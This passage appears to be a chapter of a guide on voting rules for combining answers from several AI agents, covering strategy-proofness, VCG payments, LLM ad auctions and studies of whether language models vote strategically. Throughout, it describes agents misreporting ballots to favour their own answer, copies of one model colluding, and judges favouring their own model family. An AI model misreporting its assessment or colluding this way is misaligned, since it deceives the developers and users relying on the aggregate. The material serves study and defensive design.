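An agent that works perfectly may still submit a false ballot to get a result it prefers, but only if it has a stake in the outcome. Ten copies of a model answering an exam question have no obvious stake, but an agent may have one if it represents a customer or if its developers trained it to get its own answer chosen. A rule is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others report. Most of the rules described so far are not strategy-proof.

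### Two profitable lies

Suppose three agents use the Borda count to choose among four answers, with three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last. Agents 1 and 3 rank the answers A B C D, and agent 2 ranks them B A C D. If all three report honestly, A beats B by 8 points to 7. But if agent 2 reports B C D A instead, A loses two points and B wins by 7 to 6. Agent 2 thinks A is the second-best answer but puts it last because A is the only serious rival to B.

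The other agents can do the same. If agent 1 reports A C D B, A wins again, with 6 points to 5 each for B and C. If agent 3 also reports A C D B, A and C tie at 6 points, although all three agents think C is worse than both A and B. When the French Academy of Sciences tried Borda's method, members objected that it was easy to manipulate. According to Grossi, Borda replied that his scheme was "intended for only honest men".

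Scores are just as easy to exploit. In the opening five-agent example, C won with 26 points against 23 for A and 22 for B. Agent 1 gave A 6 points, B 5 and C 4. If it reports 10, 5 and 0 instead, A rises to 27 and C falls to 22, so agent 1's favourite answer, A, wins.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that if there are at least three alternatives and each wins on some profile, a ranked rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship. Under any other such rule, an agent can sometimes gain by misreporting its ranking. The theorem covers rules that always pick a single winner without using chance.

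All these conditions are necessary. With two alternatives, majority voting is strategy-proof, since voting against your favourite can never help it. With three alternatives, A, B and C, a rule could ignore C and take a majority vote between A and B. Nobody could manipulate that rule, but C could never win, even if every agent ranked it first.

The theorem is closely related to Arrow's. Suppose a strategy-proof rule picks A, and one agent then changes its ballot without moving anything from below A to above it. The rule must still pick A. To see why, suppose it switched to X:

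- If the old ballot ranked X above A, an agent with those preferences would gain by submitting the new ballot.
- If the old ballot ranked A above X, so does the new one, and an agent with the new preferences would gain by submitting the old ballot.

Suppose that A wins on one profile and B wins on another, although each agent ranks A and B in the same order on both. If we move A and B to the top two places on every ballot, keeping their order, and list the other alternatives alphabetically, then by the argument above A must still win on the first profile and B on the second. But the two profiles are now identical, so this is impossible. A strategy-proof rule must therefore satisfy a version of IIA, and the argument used in Arrow's theorem again shows that one agent has all the power.

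A rule with a fixed decider can't be manipulated, because the decider gets its favourite by reporting it and the other agents' ballots have no effect. An informed dictator has no reason to misreport its own view either, but the agents it listens to may. In a system like LLM Council, a model could rank its strongest rival's answer last to keep the chair from choosing it. If the chair always returns the same answer for the same ballots, and any of the answers can win, the theorem applies to the chair as well.

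### Chance and restricted preferences

The random ballot also gives agents no reason to lie. An agent's ballot matters only if the lottery picks it, and then the agent gets whatever it put first. In the five-agent example, agent 5 gives C a one-in-five chance by voting honestly, and any other vote would give that chance to an answer it likes less.

Gibbard proved in 1977 that when there are at least three alternatives, drawing one agent by lot is the only lottery that is both strategy-proof and efficient. Efficient here means that an alternative cannot win if every agent prefers the same other one. The agents' chances of being drawn need not be equal. Without the efficiency condition, other lotteries are also strategy-proof, such as drawing two answers at random and holding a majority vote between them. In the four-answer example, however, that lottery would draw C and D one time in six,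 and C would win even though every agent prefers A and B.

The random ballot gives agents no reason to misreport, but it is right only as often as the average agent. A developer who expects the agents to be honest anyway would lose the benefit of a vote by using the random ballot, without gaining anything in return.

If each agent's preferences have a single peak along a line, no such sacrifice is needed. In the earlier example, with estimates of 3, 4, 6, 9 and 30 weeks for a project, the median is 6. The last agent can't raise it by reporting a larger number, and reporting a number below 6 would only lower it. If the group used the mean, which is 10.4, the same agent could get the 30 it wants by reporting 128. Grossi proves that the median is strategy-proof for an odd number of agents with such preferences.

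### Making agents pay for their influence

The theorems above assume that an agent cares only about which alternative wins. If agents also have to make payments, a lie that improves the outcome for an agent may cost it more than the improvement is worth. The best-known payment method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which picks the alternative with the highest total score and charges each agent the loss that its participation causes the others.

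If each point in the five-agent example is worth one dollar, the other four agents together value A at $17, B at $17 and C at $22. If agent 1's lie makes A win, the others lose $22 − $17 = $5, so agent 1 pays $5.

| Agent 1 reports | Winner | True value to agent 1 | Payment | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 4 (honest) | C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10, 5, 0 | A | 6 | 5 | 1 |

By lying, agent 1 gets an outcome worth 2 dollars more to it but pays 5 dollars. Agent 5 has to pay even though it is honest. Without agent 5, A would win. A is worth 23 dollars to the other agents and C only 16, so agent 5 pays 7. It values C at 10 dollars more than A, so it comes out 3 dollars ahead. If it valued C at only 6 dollars more than A, exaggerating that preference would leave it worse off.

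To see why this works in general, let *u<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) be the true value of alternative *a* to agent *i*, and let *S*<sub>−*i*</sub>(*a*) be the total of the other agents' reported scores for it. If *a* wins, agent *i* ends up with

*u<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) + *S*<sub>−*i*</sub>(*a*) − max<sub>*b*</sub> *S*<sub>−*i*</sub>(*b*).

The last term is the highest total the others could have had without agent *i*, so the agent cannot influence it. The agent therefore does best when the sum of the first two terms is as large as possible. The mechanism maximises that sum if the agent reports its true scores.

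This protects against one agent misreporting at a time. If agents 1 and 2 both report 10, 5 and 0, A wins with 31 points against 22 for B. A would still have won if either one had been absent, so neither pays anything and each gains 2 dollars. This kind of collusion is a risk when using copies of one model, because copies with the same instructions may misreport in the same way without communicating. A user could also deliberately enter several agents for this purpose.

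### Auctions for text written by several models

Researchers have designed auctions in which advertisers pay to influence what a language model writes. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, consider advertisers that each have their own model. Their example is a joint advertisement for a fictitious airline and a fictitious resort in Hawaii. The system writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each model supplies its probabilities for the next token. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is agent *i*'s probability for a token and *b<sub>i</sub>* is its bid, one version of the auction uses the weighted average

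*q* = (*b*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b<sub>n</sub>p<sub>n</sub>*)/(*b*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b<sub>n</sub>*).

If the airline bids 3 and the resort bids 1, a token that the airline's model gives 80% and the resort's gives 20% appears with probability 65%. This is equivalent to holding a random ballot for each token, in which the system draws one model with probability proportional to its bid and lets that model write the token.

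The payment is modeled on a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. An advertiser pays nothing if the same token would have appeared without its bid. Otherwise, it pays the smallest bid that would have changed the token. This rule requires that a higher bid always move the combined probabilities closer to those of the advertiser's model. The weighted average meets this condition, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities does not. Suppose one model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and another gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. With equal bids, the logarithmic method raises the first token to 56%, even though both models gave it 50%.

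Dütting and colleagues let advertisers choose their bids but assume that they don't misrepresent their models, since it seems implausible that anyone could usefully manipulate probabilities token by token. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, object that the auction is easy to manipulate without this assumption. For example, if two advertisers bid the same amount and want a token to appear 60% and 40% of the time, the average is 50%, but the first could get its 60% by submitting a model that gives the token 80%. Soumalias and colleagues also point out that an advertiser may pay for the start of a sentence and then see a later word, such as "not", reverse its meaning.

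Their own auction, MOSAIC, works with complete replies. A language model writes several candidates, and each advertiser reports how much each candidate is worth to it. Let *R*(*y*) be the total reported value of reply *y*. If the candidates come from the platform's ordinary model, the auction picks *y* with a probability proportional to

*e*<sup>*R*(*y*)/τ</sup>,

where a higher τ keeps the result closer to what the ordinary model would have written for the user. With τ = 1, a reply worth 2 units more than another is 7.4 times as likely to win. With τ = 4, it is only 1.6 times as likely. When the candidates come from another model, such as one that has read descriptions of the advertisers, the formula corrects for replies that this model writes too often or too rarely.

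MOSAIC could not simply use VCG, because VCG requires finding the best of all possible replies. If the search finds a good reply but not the best one, an advertiser might gain from a false report that steers the search to a different reply. MOSAIC's payments instead depend on how an advertiser's reports change the probabilities of the available candidates. Honest reporting is then the best strategy on average, even with only a few candidates. An advertiser can still be unlucky and pay more than the chosen reply was worth to it.

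Soumalias and colleagues limit their method to settings where it is reasonable to charge money. The method suits agents that act for advertisers, or for companies competing for the same computing power, because someone behind each agent pays. It doesn't suit copies of a model that answer a medical question. A developer could give such agents artificial credits, but losing credits deters an agent only if it can use them later. Even when real people pay, their bids depend partly on their wealth, so the auction may favour a rich person's convenience over a poor person's urgent need.

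### Is manipulation too hard to work out?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a profitable lie exists on some profile, but an agent still has to find it. Researchers have therefore looked for rules under which finding one takes too much computation. Grossi describes a simple, fast method for plurality and Borda. The agent ranks the answer it wants to win first, then fills each lower place with any answer that can go there without beating the top-ranked one.

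In the four-answer example, agents 1 and 3 together give A 6 points, B 4, C 2 and D none. Agent 2 puts B first, raising it to 7. Putting A second would raise A to 8, above B, so agent 2 ranks C second, D third and A last. The resulting ballot, B C D A, is the lie described above.

For instant runoff, finding a beneficial misreport is NP-hard when the number of alternatives can grow, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. This is weak protection. Four answers have only 24 possible rankings, so an agent that knows the other ballots can try them all. Even with many answers, the case an agent faces may be easy, because NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases.

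This kind of hardness can matter little in practice, as a related problem shows. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats the datasets in a benchmark as voters and the AI models as alternatives. A developer who trains a model on some of the test data is bribing those voters to rank the model first. Finding the cheapest set of datasets to bribe is NP-hard under both Borda and mean win rate. Mean win rate averages the share of rival models that a model beats on each dataset, and it gives the same order as Borda when there are no ties.

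The researchers nevertheless calculated the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to corrupt to put each of 4,507 models at the top of a 24-task leaderboard. The median was 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under a plain average, and 12 under both the median score and pairwise majority. Mean win rate resisted manipulation best because a developer would have to corrupt nearly every task, not because the calculation was too hard. These figures describe an outsider who changes votes, so they don't show which rule best resists a voter that misreports its own preferences.

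Keeping ballots secret may help more than choosing a rule that is hard to compute. Grossi notes that under Borda, if an agent knows nothing about the other ballots, any lie that might help it might also lead to a worse result. Many language-model systems lose this protection because they show agents one another's answers before they vote. Secrecy also works less well among copies of one model, because each copy can guess how the others will vote from how it would vote itself.

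### What neural networks learn about cheating

To test how much information a manipulator needs, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's utilities and partial information, such as the number of first places for each candidate or the winner of each head-to-head comparison, and then chose a ballot while everyone else voted honestly. The researchers compared the voter's average gain in utility with the gain of an ideal manipulator that saw every ballot.

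Borda was easy to exploit, even for fairly small networks given only the winner of each head-to-head comparison. Plurality was also highly manipulable. Instant runoff was hard for the networks to manipulate, although an ideal manipulator could gain more from it than from some other rules. Overall, minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable of the eight rules tested. Split Cycle is a Condorcet-consistent rule that discards the smallest majority in each cycle.

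The nine-agent profile from the section on ranked rules shows why lying to a Condorcet-consistent rule is risky. When the three agents that favoured C moved A above B, minimax and ranked pairs switched from B to A. If that change had been a lie meant to hurt B, those agents would have got the answer they liked least. A manipulator needs to know the sizes of the majorities to avoid this. In the experiments, networks that knew only who would win an honest vote achieved 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain under instant runoff, but gained almost nothing or lost under minimax and Split Cycle.

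The results also show that networks can learn to manipulate a voting rule even when doing so is computationally hard in general. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard to manipulate, yet networks learned to gain by manipulating it in two of the three kinds of simulated election. In the third, where voters and candidates were points on a plane, even the best networks couldn't gain by manipulating Nanson, minimax or Split Cycle.

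These networks were trained for a single purpose, and only one voter cheated at a time. When every voter can respond to the others' lies, the damage again depends on the rule. Grossi cites a result that plurality still chooses an alternative with almost as much honest support as the original winner if voters start from honest ballots and change them one at a time. The result for Borda is much worse.

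### Do language models vote strategically?

Nobody appears to have properly measured how often language models discover lies that benefit them under common voting rules when they can see all the ballots. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, published in June 2026, found no peer-reviewed study that reports this. It proposes a way to measure it but contains no results for any language model.

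The benchmark consists of 600 small elections with five voters and three to five alternatives, each decided by plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff or Copeland. The model would receive its true preferences, the other four ballots and the voting rule. A program called an oracle tries every ballot the model could submit, at most 120, to determine whether a profitable lie exists and which ballot is best. Exactly half of the elections contain a profitable lie. The design distinguishes a model that finds such a lie from one that lies to no effect. It also uses different prompts to test whether models lie only when encouraged to.

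So far, the paper reports only baselines for judging later results. On the 300 elections where a voter can gain by lying, an honest voter finds a beneficial lie 0% of the time, the oracle 100%, and a voter that fills in its ballot at random 22%. The random voter's rate is 30% under instant runoff and 13% under Borda, so chance alone would not explain a model succeeding more often under Borda than under instant runoff. However, the model would see every other ballot, so good results would show that it can work out a beneficial lie with that information, but not that it could do so if ballots were secret.

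### Evidence from markets and auctions

The closest evidence comes from matching markets, where agents rank schools or employers and a rule assigns each agent to one. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places. The agents knew everyone's preferences, which makes lying as easy as possible. A report counted as truthful only if it matched the agent's whole preference list.

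Three of the rules tested have comparable figures for people. Under random serial dictatorship, applicants choose in a random order, and each takes their favourite remaining place. This extends the random ballot to cases where every agent receives something different. Under deferred acceptance, schools accept applicants provisionally and may later replace them with applicants they prefer. An adjusted version of deferred acceptance gives applicants better places but is no longer strategy-proof.

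| Rule | Strategy-proof for applicants | Truthful models | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |

The models were more honest than people under all three rules, though the human figures for random serial dictatorship come from separate studies with different instructions. The models also responded to incentives as theory predicts, reporting more truthfully under ordinary deferred acceptance than under the adjusted version, while people were more truthful under the adjusted version.

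Lying was common under the Boston rule, which makes each acceptance final immediately. An applicant that loses its first choice may find its second choice already full, so it can do better by ranking a safer option first. Agents that misreported under this rule often got a better place, sometimes leaving others worse off. Under the adjusted version of deferred acceptance, agents that lied often did worse as a result. The models can therefore exploit a simple opportunity when they have full information, but they are less reliable when the rule is complicated.

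Gemini sometimes misreported even under top trading cycles, a strategy-proof rule in which applicants exchange their priorities at different schools and can't gain by lying. Its rate of truthful reporting was mostly between 70% and 90%. Both models' responses sometimes included the names of rules and their best strategies, although the models hadn't been given them, so part of their honesty may come from recognising textbook examples. A developer who invents a new rule can't count on the same behaviour.

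Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found an even larger difference between two models in a VCG-style auction. One bid its true value in all 30 trials, while the other did so in only one, though its bids were usually close. The item still went to the agent that valued it most in every auction. Since a false bid cannot help in such an auction, the second model's bids look more like errors than successful manipulation. A test that counts every inaccurate report as strategic would exaggerate how often models cheat.

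### Bias that looks like strategy

A model may also favour its own answers without any plan to influence the result. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four language models judged how well AI agents handled customer complaints. After the researchers adjusted for differences in how the judges used the scale, every judge gave its largest advantage to agents from its own model family. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, and much smaller for GPT-5. A judge may find a familiar style more convincing, in which case its scores are biased but still reflect its actual assessment.

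One way to tell a biased judge from a strategic one is to change only the voting rule. A biased judge should give the same ranking under Borda as under a random ballot. A strategic judge has a reason to rank strong rivals last under Borda but not under a random ballot.

A developer can limit the harm without knowing the cause. Gao and colleagues tested a version of their method that discards the rank each model gives its own answer. This stops a model from voting for itself, but a strategic model could still rank its strongest rival last. A developer worried about that should use judges whose own answers are not in the competition.
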